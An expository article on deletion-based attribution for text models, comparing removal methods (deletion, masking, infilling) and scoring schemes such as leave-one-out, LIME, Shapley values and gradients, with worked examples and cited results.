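# Deletion-based attribution for text and the problem of unnatural inputs

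## What it means to remove a word from a model's input

Deletion-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining why a machine learning model gave a particular output for a text. These methods remove a word, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes. The word's score is near zero if the output stays the same and rises with the size of the change. Researchers have applied the idea to sentiment classifiers, to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to the prompts of large language models. It is a form of occlusion, which scores any part of an input, such as a word or a patch of an image, by hiding it. In its simplest form, the method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works even on a model whose internals nobody can inspect. Most of the argument about it concerns the first step, because "removing a word" can mean several different operations.

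### What the model takes in and gives out

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), which describes in pseudocode the neural network design behind most current text models, compares ways of splitting the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters gives 36 tokens. Splitting it into words gives 7, but then the vocabulary has to be very large and still has no entry for a new word. As a compromise, tokenizers usually keep common words whole and break rarer ones into segments such as "pre" or "ing". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that underlies many text classifiers, has a vocabulary of a little over 30,000 tokens. A few of these are special tokens that do not stand for any word, including a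 mask token that marks a gap.

A text classifier is a function f that takes a sequence of tokens x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a probability for each class in a short list, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The language model behind a chatbot is a similar function with a much longer list, since it returns a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. A researcher can therefore measure how much less probable a chatbot's response becomes when a certain word is missing from the input, just as with a classifier's label.

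The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, called the token's embedding. In the design that Phuong and Hutter describe, it adds a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence, so the word "a" in third position starts out as E("a") + P(3). Without the position term, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the model the same set of vectors. The network then combines the tokens through attention. For each token, it computes a score against every token available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the tokens' vectors. Changing a text's length can therefore change the positions of its words, and changing one token can affect the vectors of the others.

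### Scores, and what makes them good

An attribution score measures how much one part of the input contributed to a given output. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, calls this score "relevance". A positive score means that the word supported the class in question, and a negative score means that it counted against it. In one of the thesis's examples, a classifier correctly labeled the review "good film, but very glum" as "positive". Scoring by deletion gave nearly all the credit to "good", with a value of 0.98, because the probability of "positive" dropped sharply without that word. For language models, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of a prompt token as the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt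 to its probability given the prompt without that token's value.

Attribution scores can look right and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Suppose one attribution method highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" in the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", an example from Basu and Chakraborty (2026), *ICE*, while another highlights "a" and "movie". Nearly every reader will find the adjectives more plausible, but they may not be the more faithful answer. The model might have picked up a quirk of its training data by which reviews that begin with "a" tend to be favourable, in which case the second method's highlights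 would be closer to the truth.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because a person who could already tell how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Basu and Chakraborty tested three language models, with about 400 examples for each, and measured how far the words highlighted by an explanation overlapped with those marked by human annotators. This overlap had almost no correlation with their measure of faithfulness (less than 0.04 in absolute value). A sample of that size could miss a weak correlation but is unlikely to miss a strong one.

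### The input that does not exist

Every deletion score compares the model's output on a text with its output on the same text without some word. The second output is undefined until someone decides what to feed the model once the word is removed. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) acknowledge that the term for the incomplete input in their formula "is not accurately defined" and needs an approximation.

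The difficulty also arises outside text. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) bring together 26 explanation methods that remove parts of the input, and they point out that most models need a value for every feature to make a prediction. A medical model with a field for the patient's age, for example, cannot run without an age. A removal method therefore has to replace the model f with a new function F, which takes the input and a list of the features to keep. Covert and colleagues require that F's result not depend on the values of the removed features, and that F agree with f when nothing is removed. Blurring part of an image fails the first condition, because a large object such as a mountain is still visible after the blur. Many functions meet both conditions, which don't determine which of them is correct. Existing methods insert zeros, grey pixels or samples from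 a generative model, average over many possible values, or train a separate model for each set of features.

A text model accepts sequences of different lengths, so deleting a word leaves a valid input and nobody has to invent a replacement value. But deleting "not" from "The film was not good" gives the model "The film was good" rather than a sentence whose fourth word is unknown. Shilpika and colleagues define leaving out a prompt token as leaving out its value, so the prompt keeps its length and the position could hold any token in the vocabulary. A language model does not report a probability for such a prompt, since it only predicts the next token from a complete run of earlier ones, so they have to reconstruct the probability by summing over the possible tokens. Before choosing a technique, anyone explaining a prediction therefore has to choose whether to ask what the model would do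 if the word had never been there or what it would do without knowing which word was there.

Deleting a word and replacing it can give quite different scores. When Harbecke deleted each word of "good film, but very glum" in turn, the largest score was 0.98 and almost all the credit went to "good". When each word was instead replaced with likely alternatives, the largest score was 0.57 and the credit was less concentrated on "good".

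### Four ways to remove "masterpiece"

The table compares the options using Harbecke and Alt's example sentence, "It's a masterpiece." For simplicity, we assume the tokenizer splits it into five tokens: "It", "'s", "a", "masterpiece" and the full stop. MASK stands for the mask token.

| Removal method | What the model receives | Length | Positions of the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It 's a . | 4 instead of 5 | The full stop moves from position 5 to 4 |
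| Placeholder | It 's a MASK . | 5 | Unchanged |
| Attention masking | It 's a masterpiece . (with "masterpiece" hidden from the other tokens) | 5 | Unchanged |
| Infilling | It 's a classic . *or* It 's a failure . | 5, if the new word is also one token | Unchanged on the same condition |

Deletion shortens the text. Hase, Xie and Bansal call it Slice Out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, which compares five removal methods. In the example, the full stop moves from position 5 to position 4, directly after "a", and takes the embedding for that position. Deleting "It" instead would have moved all four remaining tokens. Many recent language models encode the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, and in these models deletion reduces the distance between tokens on either side of the gap. A deletion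 score therefore reflects both the loss of a word and a shift in the words around it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) gives this as a reason to avoid deletion, and adds that the remaining text must be tokenized again and may split differently.

Replacing a word with a fixed placeholder keeps its position in the input. For models like BERT, the mask token is an obvious choice. Other options are the token for unknown words, the padding token that normally fills short texts up to a common length, and a vector of zeros in place of the embedding. Chatbot-style models often have no mask token, so researchers improvise. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring prompt tokens, uses zeros in its main experiments. A second run used each model family's padding token instead, keeping length and positions intact, and the proposed method was still best or tied for best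 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) replaces each removed word in the input to Meta's Llama 3.1 with the string UNKWORDS, which a tokenizer may well split into several tokens, changing the input's length.

Attention masking alters the model's computation without changing the text. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, a transformer stops one token from drawing on another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity. This makes the attention weight exactly zero, and the tokens that are still visible share the full total. Language models routinely use the same method to keep each prediction from depending on later words. To remove "masterpiece", a researcher blocks every token from drawing on it. Hase and colleagues introduced this as a removal method for explanations, and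 *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* applies it to large language models as they generate text. The hidden word keeps its position, so the full stop stays in fifth place. The method requires control over the attention mask, which a customer of a commercial chatbot normally lacks.

Infilling puts another word into the slot. Harbecke and Alt take theirs from a language model, which might supply "classic" or "failure". Because the score from a single draw would depend on chance, they draw many replacements and average the classifier's outputs. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) instead use every sufficiently likely candidate and weight each output by the candidate's likelihood. Basu and Chakraborty pick replacements from other texts in the same dataset, with little regard for whether they fit the sentence. Harbecke notes that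 the thesis's procedure forces the language model to supply exactly one token per gap. This keeps the positions fixed but rules out any longer or shorter alternative.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

An input is out-of-distribution for a model when it is unlike the model's training data. If the model had a second round of training on a specific task, Hase and colleagues use the data from that round for the comparison. For a classifier trained on complete film reviews, a fragment like "It 's a ." is unlike most of its training data.

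Kim and colleagues, who raised the problem for text, give an example in which a classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun." as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, and they attribute the drop more to the strange input than to the loss of the comma. Replacing the same comma with the word "a" gave a probability of 0.977.

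Researchers disagree about which removal methods suffer from this and how much it matters. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) holds that a mask token cancels a word's meaning without any out-of-distribution artifacts. Kim and colleagues disagree about classifiers built on BERT, because the mask token appears in BERT's original training but never in the classifier's. Basu and Chakraborty argue that every removal method produces inputs on which the model never trained, and that each method distorts them differently. Hase and colleagues consider the problem serious enough to change how developers train the model. Sridhar and colleagues study missingness bias, the systematic shift in a model's predictions that removal itself causes. They argue that this bias is often superficial and that a light correction to the model's outputs can reduce it.

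## How deletion scores are computed

The simplest deletion score, known as leave-one-out, removes a single token and keeps everything else. The score of token i is

score(i) = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives to the class being explained, and x₋ᵢ is the text without token i. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) uses this form to explain the class a text classifier predicts. Repeating the subtraction for every token gives each one a score.

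Suppose a classifier gives "The film was not good" a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probabilities in this table are invented, and for simplicity each word is one token.

| Word removed | Remaining text | Probability of "negative" | Score in probability | Score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | film was not good | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| film | The was not good | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
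| was | The film not good | 0.92 | −0.02 | −0.35 |
| not | The film was good | 0.04 | 0.86 | 7.75 |
| good | The film was not | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.95 |

Nearly all the credit goes to "not". The word "good" also counts towards "negative", because the score measures a word's effect in this sentence, and "not good" is more clearly negative than "not" with nothing after it.

The last column uses log-odds. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Kim and colleagues take the base-2 logarithm of the odds with the token and subtract the same quantity without it. They call the result the weight of evidence, and a score of 1 means that the token doubles the odds. This scale is preferable because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.990, the probability of all other outcomes grows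 tenfold, but the score in probability is only 0.009. A trivial fall from 0.600 to 0.591 gets the same score. In log-odds, the two scores are 3.3 and 0.05.

Within a single text, both scales rank the words in the same order because every score starts from the same full-text output. The choice of scale matters when averaging scores over many texts or measuring how much larger one word's score is than another's.

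*AttriBoT* (2024) subtracts log-probabilities instead for a language model's free-text responses. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) uses Qwen and Llama models as classifiers. It prompts them to choose a label, takes the probability of each label as the next token, and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. The same leave-one-out formula then works for these models and for BERT.

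Scoring a text of n tokens takes n runs, each with one token missing, plus one run on the full text. A 120-word review takes about 121 runs. The runs are independent, so a computer can process them in batches. The amount of computation becomes a problem with long prompts and large models. According to *AttriBoT*, scoring every part of the context can then take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the response.

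### From patches of images to words

Covert and colleagues trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's 19th-century method of difference, which holds that if two cases differ in only one circumstance, and only one of them shows the effect, that circumstance is part of the cause. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko turned this into a general method for explaining a classifier's individual predictions. They compared the model's prediction with its average prediction when the value of one feature varied, so their method is closer to infilling than to deletion.

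In the best-known early use of deletion on neural networks, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was recognizing the object in a photograph or guessing from its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to the lettering on the car, but the final output was most sensitive to the wheel, so judging by that feature alone would have given the wrong answer about what drove the prediction.

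Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought the approach to language. They erased three kinds of thing: single numbers in a word's vector, units inside the network, and whole words. Their score compares the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, with and without the erased part:

importance = (loss after erasure − loss before) / loss before

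They average this over all the relevant examples. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the published scores follow the version here.) A score of 1 means that erasure doubled the loss. Scores have no upper limit but cannot fall below −1, which means that erasure removed the loss completely.

For the vectors, they trained small networks on tasks such as tagging parts of speech, recognizing names and predicting how common a word is. With GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, one of the 50 numbers in each vector dominated almost every task. When they removed that number and retrained the networks, a different one became dominant. When they removed both, importance spread over the remaining numbers and performance did not drop. Both numbers tracked word frequency, and the networks could evidently use information in the other numbers instead. A high erasure score therefore shows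 that a trained network relies on a feature, even though the task may not require it.

To score words, Li and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews, labelled on a five-point scale. They compared three networks that read a sentence word by word: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, which has gates that control what it retains, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads in both directions. Words that express an opinion scored high in all three networks, and highest in the bidirectional LSTM. For example, "masterpiece" scored 104 in the bidirectional LSTM, 32 in the ordinary LSTM and 3.3 in the plain recurrent network.

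Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help a network focus on sentiment words. That may be right, but their score also tends to be higher for confident models, because it divides by the original loss. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35, the score is about 104. A similar drop, from 0.60 to 0.10, scores only 3.5. The bidirectional LSTM was the most accurate of the three networks (52.6%, against 45.3% for the plain one), so some of the gap could come from higher confidence in its original predictions.

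Negative scores are perhaps more useful, since they identify words that contributed to the model's errors. Erasing "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" helped the bidirectional LSTM recognize a positive review, as did erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Other errors came from opinion words that described the plot, appeared in ironic remarks, or belonged to a concession, as in a review of a "flat" film with one "revelatory" performance. Finding these words requires the correct label, because a negative score for the model's predicted label does not show whether the word caused a mistake.

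### The smallest set of words that flips a decision

Single-word scores cannot show which phrases or combinations of words a decision depends on. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Checking every set is feasible only for very short texts, since even a 120-word review has 2¹²⁰ subsets, which is more than 10³⁶.

They trained a second model to search instead. It goes through the text and keeps or removes each word. If the classifier then assigns a different label, the reward is 1 divided by the number of words removed, so removing three words gives twice the reward of removing six. If the label stays the same, the reward is zero. An extra penalty for switching between keeping and removing encourages the model to remove whole phrases. The classifier does not change during this training.

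The texts came from a collection of about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, averaging 120 words, with separate ratings for location, service, rooms and value. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so for each aspect the researchers selected the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the others. They explained two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention to pick out relevant words and sentences. The search generally found short phrases about the right aspect for the memory network. For the LSTM, it had to remove more words and sometimes removed passages about a different aspect or the hotel as a whole.

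Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory network is the better model. The evidence is weak, because they present only a handful of reviews and the search can miss a smaller set that also works. The LSTM was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of about 30% on rooms and value when choosing among five ratings. So its messy explanations may be faithful to a model that had not learned to separate the aspects.

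### Two words that carry the same evidence

Searching for sets of words also avoids a serious weakness of leave-one-out. Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "A brilliant, moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, 0.94 if either "brilliant" or "moving" is missing, and 0.50 if both are, while "A" and "film" make no difference. Leave-one-out gives each praise word a score of 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, so hardly anything in the review appears to matter. But removing the two words together lowers the probability by 0.45.

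Switching to log-odds does not help. Each praise word then scores 0.28, while deleting both lowers the log-odds by 4.25. The individual scores are small because deleting one praise word leaves the other, which keeps the log-odds high.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the same failure with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1 if at least one part is 1. If the first part is hidden, the answer is still 1, so the first part seems irrelevant. The same is true of the second part, so the answer appears to depend on neither part.

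Reviews often repeat their verdict, so this case is not rare. The same problem occurs when researchers apply leave-one-out to larger units. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that the method fails when a team of AI agents includes duplicates, because a duplicate does the work of whichever agent is removed. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) documents a similar failure in choosing which parts of a prompt to keep.

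Words that affect the prediction only in combination cause the opposite error. If a classifier's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.90 only when two particular words are both present, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.40. Their leave-one-out scores then total 0.80, twice the actual rise of 0.40. In general, leave-one-out scores need not add up to any particular value.

### LIME: fitting a line to many deletions

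One way to deal with redundancy is to test texts with several words missing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a popular method of this kind called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes many damaged copies of a text, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from which words are present:

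output ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_d z_d

Each z is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is missing. The fitted numbers b₁ to b_d are the words' scores. A user can limit the explanation to a few words to keep it readable.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software does this. For each copy, the software picks a number between 1 and the number of distinct words in the text, with every number equally likely. It then removes that many distinct words at random, including all their repeats, so if a review uses "good" ten times, all ten disappear. It makes 5,000 copies by default. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. By default, a copy missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has a weight of 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has a weight of 0.02.

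For the invented review, LIME generates many copies without "moving", and in those the classifier's output depends heavily on whether "brilliant" is present. With the default weights and enough copies, the fit gives each praise word about 0.165. It also gives about 0.034 each to "A" and "film", which have no effect on the classifier, because a sum of separate contributions cannot represent "either word is enough" and the fit spreads part of the mismatch over the other words.

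The results also depend on how quickly the weights fall as words disappear. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to set this rate, and in one of their examples the score of the word "came" changed from negative to positive when they adjusted it. However, they prove that LIME gives sensible scores for linear models and small decision trees, where the right answer is known.

LIME has also exposed faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held out from training. For one prediction, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, which no one could have detected from its accuracy alone.

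The computing time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. In 2016, 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

### Shapley values: averaging over every subset

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members, and they follow from a short list of requirements. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat the words (or any other features) as the players and the change in the model's output as the winnings. The score of word i is

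φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and f(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The fraction in front comes from averaging over orders. Suppose we start with no words and add them one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of word i is the average change in the output when word i is added, taken over all possible orders.

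For the invented review, only the order of the two praise words matters. If "brilliant" is added before "moving", it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.94, a gain of 0.44. If it is added after "moving", it raises the probability from 0.94 to 0.95, a gain of 0.01. Its score is the average, (0.44 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.225. "Moving" gets the same score, and the two add up to 0.45, the difference in probability between the full review and one with no praise.

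The Shapley value is the only formula that meets four requirements: the scores add up to the total change, two words with identical effects get equal scores, a word with no effect gets zero, and when two models' outputs are added together, each word's scores are added too. In the "1 OR 1" example, someone who knows neither part would put the chance of a 1 at 3/4. Knowing both parts raises this to 1, a gain of 1/4, so each part gets a Shapley value of 1/8.

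LIME and Shapley values both describe the output as a sum of contributions from individual features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values exactly when given the right weights, and they called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. It gives the most weight to copies missing very few words or nearly all of them, and the least to copies missing about half, whereas LIME's own weights fall as more words disappear.

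The table lists each method's scores for the invented review and the number of times the method runs the model on a text of n distinct words.

| Method | "brilliant" and "moving", each | "A" and "film", each | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.01 | 0 | n + 1 |
| LIME, default settings | about 0.165 | about 0.034 | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.225 | 0 | 2ⁿ |

Computing exact Shapley values takes 16 model runs for a four-word review and over a million for a 20-word one. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of the subsets or orders. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that handle both images and text, reports that an accurate estimate can take thousands of runs per example and calls this impractical for such models. FastSHAP instead trains a separate network to predict the scores in one run, so the heavy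 computation happens during training.

The extra runs may not always produce a better explanation. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) describes leave-one-out as competitive but rates LIME's explanations higher. Kernel SHAP did worse than leave-one-out in a test by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), reported in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. They had a second language model rewrite a text's highest-scoring tokens until the model being explained, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma, changed its prediction. With a good explanation, this should take few changes. On 200 film-review sentences, the rewriting covered 35.5% of tokens on average with leave-one-out scores (using a zero vector for the missing token), 44.1% with Kernel SHAP and 44.6% with random scores. An estimate from too few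 samples is mostly noise, so Kernel SHAP's result may be due more to the sampling than to Shapley values. But leave-one-out may be better when it isn't practical to run enough samples.

### What the extra deletions cost

Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values combine the model's outputs differently, but each can work with any way of removing a word. Covert and colleagues treat the removal method and the way of combining outputs as independent choices, and built more than 60 new explanation methods by mixing them. How much a removal method distorts the text matters far more when many words are removed at once. Leave-one-out runs the model on texts missing one word. LIME's altered copies of the text lack about half of its distinct words on average, and Shapley values give equal total weight to every possible number of remaining words, from none to all but one.

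Keeping a random half of the words in a sentence rarely leaves a grammatical sentence. "The plot was slow but the ending was brilliant" might become "plot was but ending", and the score of "brilliant" then depends partly on how the classifier's output changes when that word is added to the fragment. Such texts are more unusual for some models than for others. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh deleted the tokens that Kernel SHAP ranked highest, 81% of the resulting texts fell outside the normal range for an instruction-tuned Gemma, compared with under 1% for the version with extra training on the task.

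The Shapley value of 0.225 in the invented review depends on the classifier returning a neutral 0.50 for "A film." If the classifier leaned positive on short fragments and returned 0.70 instead, each praise word's Shapley value would fall to 0.125, even though the output for the full review would be unchanged. The leave-one-out scores would stay at 0.01, because leave-one-out never runs the classifier on "A film."

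## The case for deletion: text is discrete

Deleting a word can leave a fragment that nobody would write. Gradient methods, the main alternative, avoid this by keeping every word and measuring how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. Harbecke and Alt argue that such changes suit images but not language, because the altered numbers do not stand for any word.

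### How gradient methods score a word

A token's embedding eᵢ contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. The output f varies smoothly with these numbers, so each has a slope, the rate at which f changes as that number increases. The slopes for one token make up its gradient gᵢ. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the tokens.

The simplest method, sensitivity analysis, uses the size of the gradient as the score. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its slope and adds up the products:

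score(i) = eᵢ · gᵢ

Gradient times input estimates how far the output would fall if a token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays the same throughout. It therefore approximates removing the token and putting a zero vector in its place.

That assumption fails when a classifier is very confident. Suppose the natural log of the odds of "positive" is −1 when the embedding of "brilliant" is zero, and rises linearly to 7 as the embedding grows to its full size. The probability then goes from 0.27 to 0.999, so replacing the embedding with zeros would lower it by 0.73. But the probability hardly changes near 0.999, so gradient times input gives "brilliant" a score of only 0.007.

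Integrated gradients corrects this by measuring the slope at many points. It starts from a baseline, usually a text whose embeddings are all zero, and scales the embeddings up in steps until they reach their real values. The score uses the average gradient along this path:

score(i) = eᵢ · (average of gᵢ along the path)

In the example, this gives the correct answer of 0.73. The token scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the baseline.

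### The gaps between texts

Harbecke's thesis gives the fullest version of the discreteness argument. A vocabulary has a finite number of tokens and a model accepts texts only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible texts is finite. Each text is therefore an isolated point in the embedding space. A classifier may have to process "masterpiece" or "classic", but it will never receive a vector one per cent of the way from one to the other. The gradient describes the model's behaviour in these gaps between texts, where inputs have zero probability. Integrated gradients goes further from real text, because halfway along its path every word's embedding is halved.

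Images are different because a photograph with one slightly brighter pixel is still a photograph. Digital images are discrete too, since each colour value in a pixel usually has one of 256 levels. But neighbouring levels look almost identical, whereas no other word is that close to "masterpiece".

Harbecke and Alt conclude that researchers should analyse text models only at inputs with a non-zero probability, and should not rely on gradients. Two classifiers could give identical outputs for every possible text but behave differently at embedding vectors that don't correspond to any text. Every deletion score would be the same for both classifiers, but their gradients could be completely different. Implementation invariance, a common requirement for explanation methods, is that two models with the same output for every input should get the same explanation. If "input" means a text, deletion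 meets this requirement but gradients do not.

*Jacobian Scopes* gives an example of this problem. In one prompt, the word "Columbia" appeared to lead a small version of Meta's LLaMA 3.2 to predict "liberal". The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave much of the credit to the first few tokens of the prompt. This happened because the gradients near the start of the path, where the embeddings were about 1% of their normal size, were large enough to dominate the average. Those gradients fell mostly on the earliest tokens, regardless of what the tokens meant. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

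This is one prompt, and preferring "Columbia" is partly a judgement of plausibility. A larger test in the same paper removed each method's top-scoring tokens and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell. Integrated gradients did worse than gradient times input in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, about the same in five, and better in one. The path through unreal inputs evidently causes trouble for only some models.

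### A score that anyone can check

Deletion also works without access to a model's internals, and on models such as decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere. A user could type the edited text, so a sceptical reader can check the result by deleting the word and running the model.

That number also has a direct meaning. In the earlier example, "The film was not good", the score of 0.86 for "not" means that deleting the word lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.86. Gradient scores are harder to interpret. In Harbecke's thesis, the largest sensitivity score for "good film, but very glum" was 35, which cannot be a change in probability. For another review, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", Harbecke and Alt report a largest sensitivity score of 0.025, which is 1,400 times smaller. The largest deletion scores for the same two reviews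 were 0.98 and 1.

The classifier's confidence probably explains most of the difference between the two gradient scores. It gave the first review a 0.98 probability of being positive and the second a probability near zero, so its output was much flatter around the second review. The largest gradient-times-input score for that review was 0.00011, even though deleting a single word reversed the prediction.

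A deletion score is correct by definition as a description of an edit. It is open to doubt only when someone uses it to measure how much the deleted word mattered in the original text, because the edit may have had other effects.

### Possible texts and natural texts

The discreteness argument rules out points between texts, but it does not show that the remaining texts are suitable for testing a model. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 2.4 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. For example, "It 's a ." is a possible but unnatural text. Harbecke and Alt use discreteness to argue against gradients, but they also criticise deletion because the texts it produces are so improbable. Their own method is a form of infilling, which keeps the text both discrete and likely.

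Zero probability is also an unreliable sign that an input is uninformative. A vector very close to the one for "masterpiece" has zero probability as an input, yet the model's output for it is almost the same as for the real word, because the network is continuous. The fragment left after deleting a word has a small positive probability, but the model may give it a very different output for reasons unrelated to the missing word. So the serious objection to gradients is that the slope at one text may not predict how the output changes at the next real text. Harbecke grants that it sometimes does, especially when training has kept the model's function smooth, but says that researchers need to check this before using gradients.

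Some removal methods also go outside the set of possible texts. Replacing a word's embedding with zeros creates an input that no user could type, and attention masking changes the computation instead of the input. A mask token has its own embedding but does not appear in ordinary writing. The discreteness argument therefore supports deletion and infilling, but not occlusion in general.

Even deletion can break the rule if it removes tokens instead of words. Suppose a tokenizer splits "masterpieces" into "master", "piece" and "s", but has a single token for "masters". Deleting "piece" leaves "master" followed by "s", a sequence the tokenizer would never produce from "masters". Deleting whole words and tokenizing the text again avoids this problem, but the later words still change position.

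### Deleting words and masking their vectors

A recent experiment suggests that masking, which researchers sometimes treat as a convenient substitute for deletion, can give quite different results from it. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that classifies short video clips as negative, neutral or positive from their words, sound and pictures. BERT first turns the transcript into one vector per token, and the rest of the system combines these vectors with the sound and picture streams.

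To test the system on damaged clips, they removed a continuous stretch covering 40% of the positions from one, two or all three streams. For the words, they first tried running BERT on the full transcript and then masking the vectors of the missing tokens. They also tried deleting the missing characters from the transcript before running BERT, keeping the sound, the pictures and the pattern of gaps the same. They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to the three classes.

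| Input to the system | Macro-F1 on 728 validation clips |
|---|---|
| Complete clips | 0.634 |
| Damaged clips, words masked after BERT | 0.639 |
| Damaged clips, words deleted before BERT | 0.607 |

Masking did not seem to lower the score, but deletion lowered it by about three points. Kong and colleagues explain that the unmasked vectors still carried traces of the masked words. BERT's attention had already mixed information between tokens, so masking the vector for "not" does not remove that word's influence on the vector for "good".

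The true effect of losing words may be larger than the table suggests, because only four of the seven combinations of damaged streams include the text. But some of the fall could come from giving BERT unnatural input rather than from lost information, since the cuts sometimes split words and always removed a long stretch of the transcript. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. It also provides little evidence about attention masking, because if the model hides a word from all other tokens in every layer, no trace of it can reach them. The lesson applies to methods that mask a word after the network has started to process it.

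### How much the methods disagree

If slopes predicted the effects of real edits, gradient scores and deletion scores would usually agree. Harbecke and Alt tested this with classifiers based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. For each sentence, they calculated the correlation between the word scores from two methods, then averaged these correlations over all the sentences. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

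Harbecke's thesis gives the results for every pair of methods. "Unknown token" means replacing a word with the token for unknown words.

| Methods compared | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infilling and deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Infilling and unknown token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Infilling and sensitivity analysis | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Infilling and gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
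| Infilling and integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Deletion and unknown token | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
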